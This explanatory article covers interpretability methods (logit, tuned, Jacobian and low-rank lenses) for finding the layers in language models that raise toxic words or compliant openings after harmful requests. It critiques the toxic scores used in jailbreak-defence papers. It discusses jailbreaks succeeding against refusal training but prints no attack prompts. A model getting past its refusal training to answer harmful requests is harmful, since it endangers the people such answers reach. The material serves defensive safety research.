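# Layers That Amplify Unsafe Content in Language Models and How They Are Located

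## How a language model builds its next word, and what counts as unsafe

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, computing each piece by passing lists of numbers (vectors) through a stack of layers. Most of the models that researchers take apart have a few dozen layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Interpretability researchers, who study how a network arrives at its output, have looked for the layers that matter most when that output is abusive or dangerous. Several studies report that a few layers, mostly late ones, raise the probability of toxic words, or of openings such as "Sure" that begin an answer to a harmful request. If they are right, developers could monitor those layers while a model runs, or alter them. How far these findings hold depends on how each study defines a layer's effect and unsafe content.

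### From tokens to probabilities

A language model generates text one token at a time. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next token.

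A language model has a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. It starts by looking up the embedding of each token in the text and placing it at that token's position. In GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 often used in toxicity research, each vector has 1,024 numbers. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a layer removes earlier content by adding its negative.

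Each layer makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from the attention block, which brings in information from earlier in the text. For a given position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then mixes their contents in those proportions. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The second addition comes from the MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), which works on one position at a time. Each MLP block in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*).

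Write h(ℓ) for the residual stream after layer ℓ at one position, a(ℓ) for what the attention block adds and m(ℓ) for what the MLP block adds. The update for one layer is then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

The attention block computes a(ℓ) from the streams at this position and the earlier ones. The MLP block then computes m(ℓ) from h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ). In most current models, each block first rescales its input to a standard size, a step called normalisation.

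After the last layer, L, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector u(w) for each token w in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, the logit. A high logit means that the final stream points in the same direction as that token's vector. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

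P(w) = exp(logit(w)) / (sum of exp(logit(v)) over all tokens v)

### Why the logit is a sum over layers

The final stream is a sum, and multiplying by the unembedding preserves sums. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, spell out the consequence. Leaving normalisation aside,

logit(w) = u(w)·h(0) + sum over layers of [ u(w)·a(ℓ) + u(w)·m(ℓ) ]

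Every block in every layer therefore adds its own positive or negative term to every token's score. Researchers call calculating these terms direct logit attribution.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 28 layers, for one-word answers while telling it not to use the obvious word ("Paris", say, for the capital of France). On prompts where the model would have given that word at least 80% of the time without the ban, the MLP block in the last layer added 12.4 logits to the forbidden word when the model broke the rule and 9.7 when it obeyed. The attention block in the same layer subtracted 0.8 logits when the model broke the rule and 1.2 when it obeyed.

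Normalisation complicates this because the final step divides the stream by its overall size, which depends on all the layers, so each layer's share depends partly on the others. Rana measures the divisor in the actual run and holds it fixed, so the terms add up to the model's real logit. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) leaves normalisation out of the algebra.

The sum also holds only for logits. Softmax is strongly nonlinear, so, as *IG-Lens* (2026) points out, these terms cannot be read as contributions to probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, whatever its starting probability. That takes a token from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%, so a layer can raise a swearword's logit by that much and the model will still almost never produce it.

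A layer's term doesn't include the layer's effect on later layers. Those layers take its output as input and may add something of their own as a result. They may also cancel what it wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents such erasure in a four-layer model and shows that attributions that ignore it are misleading, because a large early contribution may be gone by the end.

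Some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1. Rana counts from 0, so layer 27 is the last of 28. Ferrando and colleagues reserve 0 for the embedding and call the last layer L. Lee and colleagues write the last of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers as L−1, so their layer 19 is the twentieth. An off-by-one error matters little for a claim about "late layers" but a good deal for editing a particular layer.

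### Three things that papers call unsafe

A model's likely output depends first on its training. A base model has only learned to predict text, mostly from the web and books, so it continues whatever text it is given and tends to complete a half-written insult. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on requests and suitable responses, so that it answers a question where a base model might just add more questions. This stage usually includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests with an opening such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". A jailbreak prompt gets a model to comply with a harmful request despite that training.

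The oldest sense of "unsafe" is toxic wording, and much of the work on it uses base models. The usual definition of toxic wording comes from Perspective API, an automated scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, which describes it as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make people leave a discussion. But a model can correctly give abusive words a high probability without insulting anyone, as when a student asks for the passage in a novel where one character calls another a filthy coward and the model quotes it accurately.

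Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, but automatic tools often fail to. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested detectors on replies that experts had written to rebut hate speech. These replies often repeat the phrases they attack, and Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of them. The human raters in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also found it unclear whether quoting toxic text should count as toxic. Fiction may be especially likely to be flagged wrongly, since *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) cites a training corpus in which the books scored as more toxic, on average, than text of the kind found in news or on Wikipedia.

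Studies of instruction-tuned models focus on the first word of the reply. "Sure" is harmless when the user has asked for a cake recipe, but it suggests that refusal training has failed when the user has asked for a nerve agent. The token and its unembedding vector are identical in both cases, so a layer that raises the logit of "Sure" promotes compliance in general, and whether that is unsafe depends on the request. Even after a harmful request, "Sure" is only weak evidence that the rest of the reply will be harmful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that an answer without an explicit refusal may contain nothing useful to a wrongdoer, partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable.

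Content can also be harmful when its language is pleasant. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of questions and answers with human safety labels, gives the example of a user who asks how to synthesise methamphetamine. A detailed, accurate, step-by-step reply counts as helpful, even though the exchange is classed as extremely harmful. Such a reply can be harmful without containing a swearword or opening with "Sure". The annotators therefore judged each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, rather than rating how toxic the wording was.

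Harmful substance is the kind of unsafe content most people care about and the hardest to attribute to a particular layer. The danger comes from how hundreds of ordinary tokens fit together, so researchers have no single token whose logit they can follow through the network. Studies of layers mostly track toxic words or opening words because those are easy to measure. Applying their findings to dangerous answers requires separate evidence.

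### Prompts and measures

This research often uses two sets of prompts. RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) contains about 100,000 half-sentences from web pages, each with a toxicity score, for a model to continue. AdvBench (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2023) contains about 500 harmful instructions, each paired with the start of a compliant reply ("Sure, here is ...") that an attack tries to make the model produce.

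Work with RealToxicityPrompts usually relies on automatic toxicity scores. Perspective scores text from 0 to 1, and text above 0.5 counts as toxic. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 short continuations per prompt, then reported the average of each prompt's highest score and the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. For GPT-2, that share was 48% for non-toxic prompts and 88% for toxic ones. They also judged 100 pieces of GPT-2 text themselves and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them, but they warn that such detectors rely too heavily on swearwords and slurs. In a study of layers, a change that removes only the swearwords may therefore look more effective than it is.

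The scores also change over time because Jigsaw has retrained the service over the years, often without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts text, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Toxicity figures from different years are therefore comparable only if someone has rescored all the text on the same version. Rescoring will soon be impossible because the service closes after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

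Toxicity scores are a poor guide to whether a response's content is harmful. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) used Perspective to score models' responses to jailbreak prompts and found fairly low toxicity for most models. A model could get a low average by refusing every prompt or by politely explaining whatever it was asked.

Jailbreak research mostly reports the attack success rate, the share of harmful or adversarial prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer. This rate depends on how answers are judged to be harmful. The simplest method looks for stock phrases. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), for example, counts a response as a refusal if it begins with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or a similar phrase, or contains the words "language model". The rule worked in a hand check of 200 of the paper's responses. But when phrase matching is used to measure attack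 success, it counts every non-refusal as a success, including useless answers.

The alternative is judged harmfulness, where people or a second language model grade the whole answer. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, the judge decides whether the response explicitly refuses, then rates how convincing and how specific it is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge must pick the higher score when in doubt. According to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, earlier automated evaluators significantly overstated how well jailbreaks work. The choice of measure matters even more for research on layers, because an edit that changes only the opening words of a reply can greatly change a phrase-matching score.

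Researchers also measure perplexity because damaging a layer badly enough can make a model produce gibberish, which is neither toxic nor dangerous and therefore scores very well on safety tests. Perplexity measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next, so lower is better. Lee and colleagues measured 21.7 for unmodified GPT-2 medium on a set of Wikipedia articles, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among 22 equally likely tokens. A model can keep a good perplexity on Wikipedia and still get worse at following instructions, so perplexity is only a first check for instruction-tuned models.

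## Reading a prediction from the middle of the network

A model applies its unembedding matrix only after the last layer. But the residual stream has the same number of entries at every depth, so a researcher can multiply the vector after any layer by the same matrix and get a full set of token probabilities, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This method, called the logit lens, dates from 2020, and much of the evidence about layers and unsafe words relies on it or its successors. However, training rewards a model only for its final output, so a reading from an earlier layer may be informative or close to noise.

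### The logit lens by hand

Write u(w), as before, for the unembedding vector of token w, h(ℓ) for the residual stream after layer ℓ, and norm for the model's final normalisation. The logit lens gives token w the score

lens logit(w, ℓ) = u(w) · norm(h(ℓ))

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After the last layer, this is simply the model's output. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the reading at an earlier layer as setting everything that the later layers would have added to zero.

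Suppose a toy model has two numbers in its residual stream and three tokens in its vocabulary. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "Sorry", (0, 1) for "Sure" and (0.5, 0.5) for "The". We leave out normalisation for now. A user has asked for something harmful, and the state after some middle layer is (2, 1). The logits are 2 for "Sorry", 1 for "Sure" and 1.5 for "The". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 4.48, which sum to 14.59, so the probabilities are about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. If the model stopped here, it would most likely refuse.

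The next layer adds (−1, 2), which makes the state (1, 3). The logits become 1, 3 and 2, and the probabilities about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The reading changes from refusal to compliance in this one layer, so a search for the source of the harmful answer would start there. The logit of "Sure" rises by 2, which equals u(Sure) · (−1, 2), the term that direct logit attribution assigns to this layer. Without normalisation, the two methods always give the same value for what one layer adds.

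Llama models normalise the vector by dividing it by its root mean square, which is about 1.58 for (2, 1) and 2.24 for (1, 3). This changes the probabilities to 0.44, 0.24 and 0.32 for the first state, and to 0.20, 0.49 and 0.31 for the second. "Sure" still overtakes "Sorry", but its probability rises less, from 0.24 to 0.49 instead of from 0.19 to 0.67.

Dividing by the size of the vector keeps the reading the same when the state grows but still points the same way. Without this division, doubling the state from (2, 1) to (4, 2) would raise the probability of "Sorry" from 0.51 to 0.67. The drawback is that each layer's reading has its own divisor, so the difference between two readings mixes what the layer added with how much it changed the vector's length. Real models also multiply each entry by a learned factor, which can change the order of the tokens, and GPT-2 subtracts the average entry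 first. Papers differ on whether to normalise. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, write the logit lens without normalisation, while Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, applies GPT-2's final normalisation at every layer.

In GPT-2, the model on which the lens was introduced in 2020, the readings get closer to the model's final prediction fairly steadily through the layers. Kongmanee gave GPT-2 several documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. The right token usually first ranked at the top of the reading in the middle or later layers. When the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt, the model needed more layers to settle on that token after it first appeared.

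### When layers do not share coordinates

The logit lens works only if the middle layers use the same coordinates as the output layer. In the toy model, the first number has to represent "towards Sorry" at every depth. This is plausible because layers only add to the residual stream, but nothing guarantees it. Suppose the middle layers kept the two numbers in the opposite order and a later layer swapped them back. A state on its way to "Sorry" would then be (1, 2), and the lens would give "Sure" a probability of 0.51. The reading would be wrong even though the model was working correctly. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the assumption of one shared coordinate system holds near the output but often fails in earlier layers.

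Belrose and colleagues documented several failures of the lens. For one passage they ran through GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. With BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read rather than a prediction of the next one.

They also found a consistent tilt towards some tokens. To measure it, they averaged the lens probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the averaged final probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a final distribution p and a lens distribution q, this is

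KL(p‖q) = sum over tokens w of p(w) × log( p(w) / q(w) )

The KL divergence is zero when p and q match and grows when q gives little probability to tokens that p favours. If the toy model's final output is (0.09, 0.67, 0.24), the earlier reading of (0.51, 0.19, 0.31) is 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits, away from it. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.) For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tilt was 4 or 5 bits. The same measure between the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, which differ in size by a factor of 75, is 0.0068 bits.

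A bias of that size matters for research on toxicity. If the lens ranks a certain swearword highly at layer 10 on every prompt, a high rank on a toxic prompt is weak evidence that the toxic content caused it. Researchers need to compare that rank with the word's rank on harmless prompts at the same layer.

Belrose and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. First, the logit lens leaves out what later layers add, which may be far from zero on average. Second, the statistics of the states change with depth. A few entries with very large variance appear at some layers and not at others (in Pythia-12B, two of them appear at layer 4). Even without those entries, the pattern of variation drifts from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the end.

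A weak reading also doesn't show that the information is missing. Kongmanee contrasts the lens with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property from internal states. A probe might still find the answer when the lens reading is poor. A good lens reading is more informative, because it places the answer along a direction that the output layer uses. The layer may also be processing something other than the next token. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists earlier findings of this kind, including that one state can carry information about tokens several positions ahead and that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before producing another language.

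### Lenses fitted to the model's own output

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for both causes. It passes the state through a learned translation before the usual reading:

tuned lens logit(w, ℓ) = u(w) · norm( A(ℓ)h(ℓ) + b(ℓ) )

Each layer has its own matrix A(ℓ) and vector b(ℓ). Multiplying by a matrix and then adding a constant vector is called an affine map. The matrix converts the coordinates, and the vector makes up for the average contribution of the later layers. In the toy model with swapped numbers, a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) turns (1, 2) back into (2, 1), which puts "Sorry" at 0.51 again.

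Training does not change the model. The translation starts as the identity, so the tuned lens is at first identical to the logit lens. Over 250 steps, the training program runs ordinary text through the model and adjusts A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) to reduce the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens reading. The target is the model's prediction even when it is wrong about the next word. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned, a familiar problem with probes.

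In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth and largely removed its bias. Belrose and colleagues also trained a tuned lens on LLaMA-13B and applied it to Vicuna-13B, a chat model made by further training LLaMA on conversations. On a set of helpful and harmless dialogues, it did about as well as a lens trained directly on Vicuna. Jailbreak researchers may therefore be able to reuse a base model's lens on its chat version, though Vicuna is a 2023 model and heavier refusal training might change the internal states more.

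They then tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They searched for the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens reading, removed each one from the model, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. At least in this model, the lens therefore picks up information that the model uses. The depth at which that information turns into a preference for a particular word is harder to determine.

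### What the state holds now and what the model will write later

A lens fitted to the final output may show what the model will eventually write rather than what the current state favours. For example, the toy model's state could include a third number that marks a request as harmful and that the unembedding ignores. If the state after some middle layer is (1, 1, 2), the logit lens gives each of the three tokens a probability of one third. A later layer adds the third number to the first, so the state becomes (3, 1, 2), and the model refuses, giving "Sorry" a probability of 0.67.

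If the later layer always does this, a trained lens will learn to do the same. It will give "Sorry" a probability of 0.67 at the middle layer, before anything in the model has raised that token's logit. The prediction is correct, but a researcher could wrongly take it as evidence that the middle layer promotes refusal tokens, when that layer recognises harm and a later layer promotes the tokens.

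Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts where the model works through unstated intermediate steps. They consider it less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting those steps. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing out the steps. Their own lens gave "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers the next piece of the word "crookedly". Training a lens to match the output would reward it only for predicting that piece of "crookedly".

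Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens, interprets a state by the effects it tends to have. For each layer, they measured how a small change to the state alters the final residual stream at the same position and all later ones, then averaged the result over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J(ℓ). They read the prediction from J(ℓ)h(ℓ) instead of h(ℓ). The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) is the identity. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers but differ in earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues still found the logit lens quite useful in practice.

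The Jacobian lens also has limits. It shows only single tokens, so, as Barez and colleagues point out, a reading of "photo" could refer to photographs or be the start of "photoperiodism". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens is informative only from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Because J(ℓ) is an average, the lens can miss what a state does on an unusual prompt, and jailbreak prompts are often unusual.

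The objection to trained lenses has limits. A trained lens is an affine map, which can only rearrange what is already in the state, so it can't predict an outcome that the state contains no information about. It also doesn't always reproduce the model's final answer. When Belrose and colleagues gave models examples with deliberately wrong answers, the tuned lens reading at an early layer was more accurate than the final output, which had fallen to chance.

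The logit lens is suited to finding what a layer has already written in output coordinates, while a trained lens is suited to finding what an observer could predict at that depth. Neither establishes cause. Barez and colleagues note that the decoded tokens represent at most information that someone could recover from the state, which the model may not use.

### Lenses for a 70-billion-parameter model

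The number of entries in a full translation matrix is the square of the stream's width. Llama-3.3-70B has a width of 8,192, so each matrix has about 67 million entries. Placing a lens at six points in every layer would take 32 billion entries, nearly half the model's own parameter count.

In August 2026, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, presented a cheaper design named OmniLens. Its translation matrix is

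T(ℓ) = I + (α/r) · B(ℓ)C(ℓ)

where I is the identity, B(ℓ) is a tall matrix with r columns, C(ℓ) is a wide one with r rows, and α is a fixed scale. With the recommended r of 64, the product can correct the state only along 64 directions, and everything else passes through as it does in the logit lens. Each lens on the 70B model then needs about a million numbers. B(ℓ) starts at zero, so training again begins from the logit lens.

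The second saving concerns the vocabulary. Comparing the lens with the model on all 128,256 tokens, for every lens and position, takes a great deal of memory. The version that Pettyjohn and colleagues recommend computes the KL terms exactly for the tokens the model ranks highest (512 in the large models) and estimates the rest from a weighted random sample. A simpler version ignores the rest. The difference could be important for work on toxicity, because a refusal-trained model will often rank a swearword well below its top 512, and a lens trained with the simpler version then gets no training signal for that word.

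There are 482 lenses, with six in each of the 80 layers, one at the embedding and one at the final normalisation. They read the residual stream at several points, as well as the inputs and outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. The block outputs give a finer view because each shows only that block's contribution.

The objection to trained lenses is stronger here, however, because OmniLens fits all 482 lenses to the model's final prediction, including those that take only one block's output as input. A block's output may correlate with a particular final prediction without promoting it. And when the output carries almost no information about the next token, the best-fitting lens will give each token a probability close to its average frequency.

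Restricting the lens to 64 directions reduces its accuracy slightly in late layers and more in early ones. On GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the low-rank lens and a full tuned lens gave the same top token 89% of the time at the last layer and 57% at the first. The low-rank lens differed from the model's own prediction by 0.04 nats at the last layer and by about 1.0 nats on average over the first four. The training method that uses less compute raised the average over the first four layers to 1.6 nats, and its ranking of the top tokens in those layers had a slight negative correlation with the full tuned lens's ranking.

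The full tuned lens also gave its worst readings at early layers. Some of that error may come from information missing from the hidden state. If the attention blocks have not yet brought in the word that determines the prediction, no translation can recover it from the state, and the KL divergence does not distinguish missing information from a bad translation.

### How far the lenses agree

Pettyjohn and colleagues compared lenses on finding the attention heads that write toxic words, a task close to locating the layers that amplify unsafe content. They ran 200 toxic comments through each model, decoded what each head contributed at the last position, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were on a list of toxic words. They then ranked all the heads by this count, which is a simple form of toxic score. The table compares the logit lens with their recommended trained lens. The last two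 columns show the count for the second half of the layers divided by the count for the first half.

| Model | Rank correlation between the two lenses | Shared heads among the top five | Late-to-early ratio, logit lens | Late-to-early ratio, trained lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.73 | 4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.12 | 3 | 1.9 | 167 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.02 | 5 | 1.1 | 72 |

At 70 billion parameters, the two rankings are essentially unrelated, although both lenses identify the same five heads as the strongest. Pettyjohn and colleagues explain that the correlation covers all heads, most of which write almost no toxic words, so their order is mostly noise. That is surely part of the reason, but the rankings also disagree well above these inert heads. Their top quarters overlap by 27%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. In a large model, the logit lens can find a handful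 of prominent heads, but its ranking of the others provides very little information.

Nobody has a correct ranking to compare with, so the low correlation doesn't prove the logit lens wrong. The rankings from trained lenses don't match one another closely either. On GPT-2, the recommended lens had a correlation of 0.61 with the low-rank lens, lower than its correlation with the logit lens. On Llama-3-8B, the recommended lens had a correlation of 0.41 with the low-rank lens and only 0.26 with a full tuned lens. The second comparison was somewhat unfair to the tuned lens, because Pettyjohn and colleagues had fitted it to the residual stream and not to attention outputs. At 70B, they had only one trained lens, so they couldn't compare trained lenses with one another.

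The identity of the strongest head is more stable. All four lenses ranked the same head in layer 23 of Llama-3-8B first, and the three trained lenses did so again when Pettyjohn and colleagues retrained them from two other random starts. On GPT-2, the lenses split between a head in layer 8 and one in layer 11. In the 70B model, the lenses agreed on the top head, but it accounted for only 3% of the toxic words that the recommended lens found, compared with 12% in the 8B model.

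The last two columns cast doubt on the idea that late layers amplify toxic words. With the recommended lens, 167 times as many toxic words appeared in the second half of Llama-3-8B as in the first. The ratio was 1.9 with the logit lens, and 2.5 and 2.1 with the other two trained lenses. All four lenses showed more toxic words in the second half, but the size of the difference depends almost entirely on the lens. The ratio also depends on the count in the first half, where every lens is least accurate. On the 70B model, the logit lens showed hardly any difference between the halves.

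The count also can't distinguish a head that responds to toxic text from one whose reading always leans towards swearwords, because all 200 prompts were toxic.

Pettyjohn and colleagues also repeated the removal test that Belrose and colleagues had used on Pythia. For GPT-2, the effect that the full tuned lens predicted for each direction correlated at 0.71 with the real effect on the model, compared with 0.40 for the logit lens. For Llama-3-8B, the correlations for all lenses, including the logit lens, were between 0.52 and 0.65. A trained lens predicts the output better, but at that size it was no better at identifying which directions the model depends on. A strong toxic reading at some point in the network also did not reliably mark a good place to intervene.

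### How early the output can be read

If a middle layer already gives the final answer, the software can skip the remaining layers to save computation, a technique called early exit. Measurements of early exit therefore show how well middle layers predict the output, and they cover newer models than most lens studies do.

In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) applied the output layer directly to intermediate states and compared the resulting logits with the final ones. In Llama-2-7B, similarity rose early and smoothly with depth. In Llama-3-8B and the Qwen models, it stayed fairly low through most of the network and rose steeply near the end. In Qwen2-7B, it was low or negative in most layers.

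They then estimated the most that early exit could save. Their test used the similarity to the final output to determine when to stop, which no real system could do, and allowed a loss of up to about five points of accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-2-7B could skip 4.7% of its layers on average, Llama-3-8B 0.2%, Qwen3-8B 0.1% and Qwen2-7B none. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, could skip the most, at 7.3%.

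Training appears to make predictions form in later layers. As Pythia-12B was pretrained, a stretch of low similarity developed in its middle layers. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B matched its final logits at a later layer than the base version did. This complicates research on refusals and jailbreaks, because the instruction-tuned models used in that research have middle layers that are harder to read with the plain logit lens.

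The trend has exceptions. Larger models within a family usually scored higher. Wei and colleagues also conclude that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP sub-networks, suit early exit less well than ordinary models. But GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, so the design alone can't determine how well a model suits early exit.

Low similarity in these tests may mean that the middle layers of newer models don't yet encode a definite token prediction, or that they encode one in coordinates the output layer can't decode. Wei and colleagues didn't use a trained translation into the output layer's coordinates, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

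Pettyjohn and colleagues' figures suggest that the choice of lens also affects the layer at which a model appears to settle on a prediction. They recorded the layer after which each lens's top token stopped changing, a common definition of that point. On Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the full tuned lens put it four to five layers earlier on average than the low-rank lenses did. The logit lens came within one layer of the tuned lens on only a quarter of the examples. A claim that a model settles on "Sure" at layer 20 is therefore uncertain by several layers because of the choice of lens alone.

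## What it means to say that a layer amplifies unsafe tokens

Two papers on defending chat models against jailbreaks used lens readings to compute a toxic score, which measures how strongly the reading after each layer favours certain unsafe tokens. Both found high scores in late layers and concluded that those layers promote harmful answers. But a lens reads the whole residual stream, including what earlier layers added, so a layer can get a high score even if it lowered the probability of the unsafe tokens.

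### Two toxic scores

Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, chose ten affirmative tokens: "absolute", "certain", "definite", "glad", "course", "sure", "yes", "happy", "delight" and "please". They gave each model 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, decoded the state after every layer and added up the probabilities of the ten tokens. The score is the average over the N prompts:

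S(ℓ) = (1/N) × sum over prompts of [ sum over affirmative tokens t of P(t, ℓ) ]

Here P(t, ℓ) is the lens probability of token t after layer ℓ. After the last layer, the score is the average probability that the model's next token is one of the ten.

The score generally rose with depth. It spiked at layer 28 in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and across layers 21 to 24 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both models have 32 layers, which Ouyang and colleagues number from 0 to 31. Their defence, Layer-AdvPatcher, retrains layers 29 and 30 in Mistral and layers 30 and 31 in Llama-2, which are later than the layers where the score spiked. A switch to counting from 1 might explain the difference for Mistral, but not for Llama-2.

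A year earlier, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, had used a ratio instead of a sum. They took jailbreak prompts that had already produced harmful answers and noted the token t that the model finally wrote. The score compares the lens value of that token with the highest value of any token at the same layer:

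T(ℓ) = v(t, ℓ) / (highest v(w, ℓ) over all tokens w)

"Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing" calls a layer toxic if its average score is above 0.5. Using 500 jailbreak prompts, the paper identifies layers 29, 30 and 31 as toxic in both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Its defence, LED, trains the model until those layers decode to refusals.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a layer whose reading is 0.6 for "Sorry" and 0.4 for "Sure", in a model that goes on to write "Sure". The ratio is 0.4/0.6, about 0.67, so the layer counts as toxic even though its reading is higher for the refusal token. The summed score for the same reading is 0.4. Ouyang and colleagues set no cutoff and look for layers that stand out, so 0.4 would be a spike if the neighbouring layers scored 0.05 and a dip if they scored 0.7.

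The table adds two invented readings on which the scores disagree, again for a model that finally writes "Sure".

| Lens reading after the layer | Summed probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" 0.6, "Sure" 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Top token 0.03, "Sure" 0.02, thousands of other tokens share the rest | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| "Sorry" 0.5, "Sure" 0.2, "yes" 0.15, "certain" 0.1, other tokens 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

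In the second row, the layer gives no token much probability, but its ratio is still above the cutoff. In the third, several affirmative tokens together have almost as much probability as "Sorry", but the ratio includes only the one the model wrote.

The ratio's units are also unclear. Zhao and colleagues call the same values both logits and probabilities. The values in their example add up to 1, which suggests they are probabilities. If they were logits, the ratio would have no fixed meaning, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Adding 1 to both values would raise the ratio from 0.67 to 0.875, and subtracting 0.3 from both would lower it to 0.33, below the cutoff.

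Even with probabilities, the ratio favours late layers because t is the token that the model itself wrote. If the model always writes its most likely token, t has the highest value after the last layer, and the ratio there is exactly 1. The layers just before the last usually have similar readings, so they score highly too. High scores at layers 29 to 31 therefore show that the model was about to write t, and they would look much the same for a harmless answer, such as "Paris" after a question about the capital of France.

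### Level and increment

Both scores measure a level, meaning how strongly the state favours a token after a given layer. The claim that a layer amplifies a token is about an increment, meaning what that layer itself added. Leaving normalisation aside, the level after layer ℓ is the embedding's contribution plus all the increments so far:

level(w, ℓ) = u(w) · h(ℓ)

increment(w, ℓ) = u(w) · [ a(ℓ) + m(ℓ) ] = level(w, ℓ) − level(w, ℓ−1)

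Equal increases in a token's logit can produce very unequal increases in its probability. Suppose the vocabulary contains one target token and 50,000 others. Each layer adds 2 to the target's logit, while the others stay at 0. If the target's logit is z, its probability is e^z / (e^z + 50,000).

| Target's logit after the layer | Added by the layer | Probability | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
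| 6 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 14 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

Every layer adds the same amount to the token's logit, but a plot of probability against depth would be almost flat for several layers and then rise steeply. A researcher might wrongly conclude that only the last three layers amplify the token. The probability stays low in the early layers because the token's weight is small compared with the combined weight of 50,000 other tokens, which it matches only when its logit reaches about 10.8.

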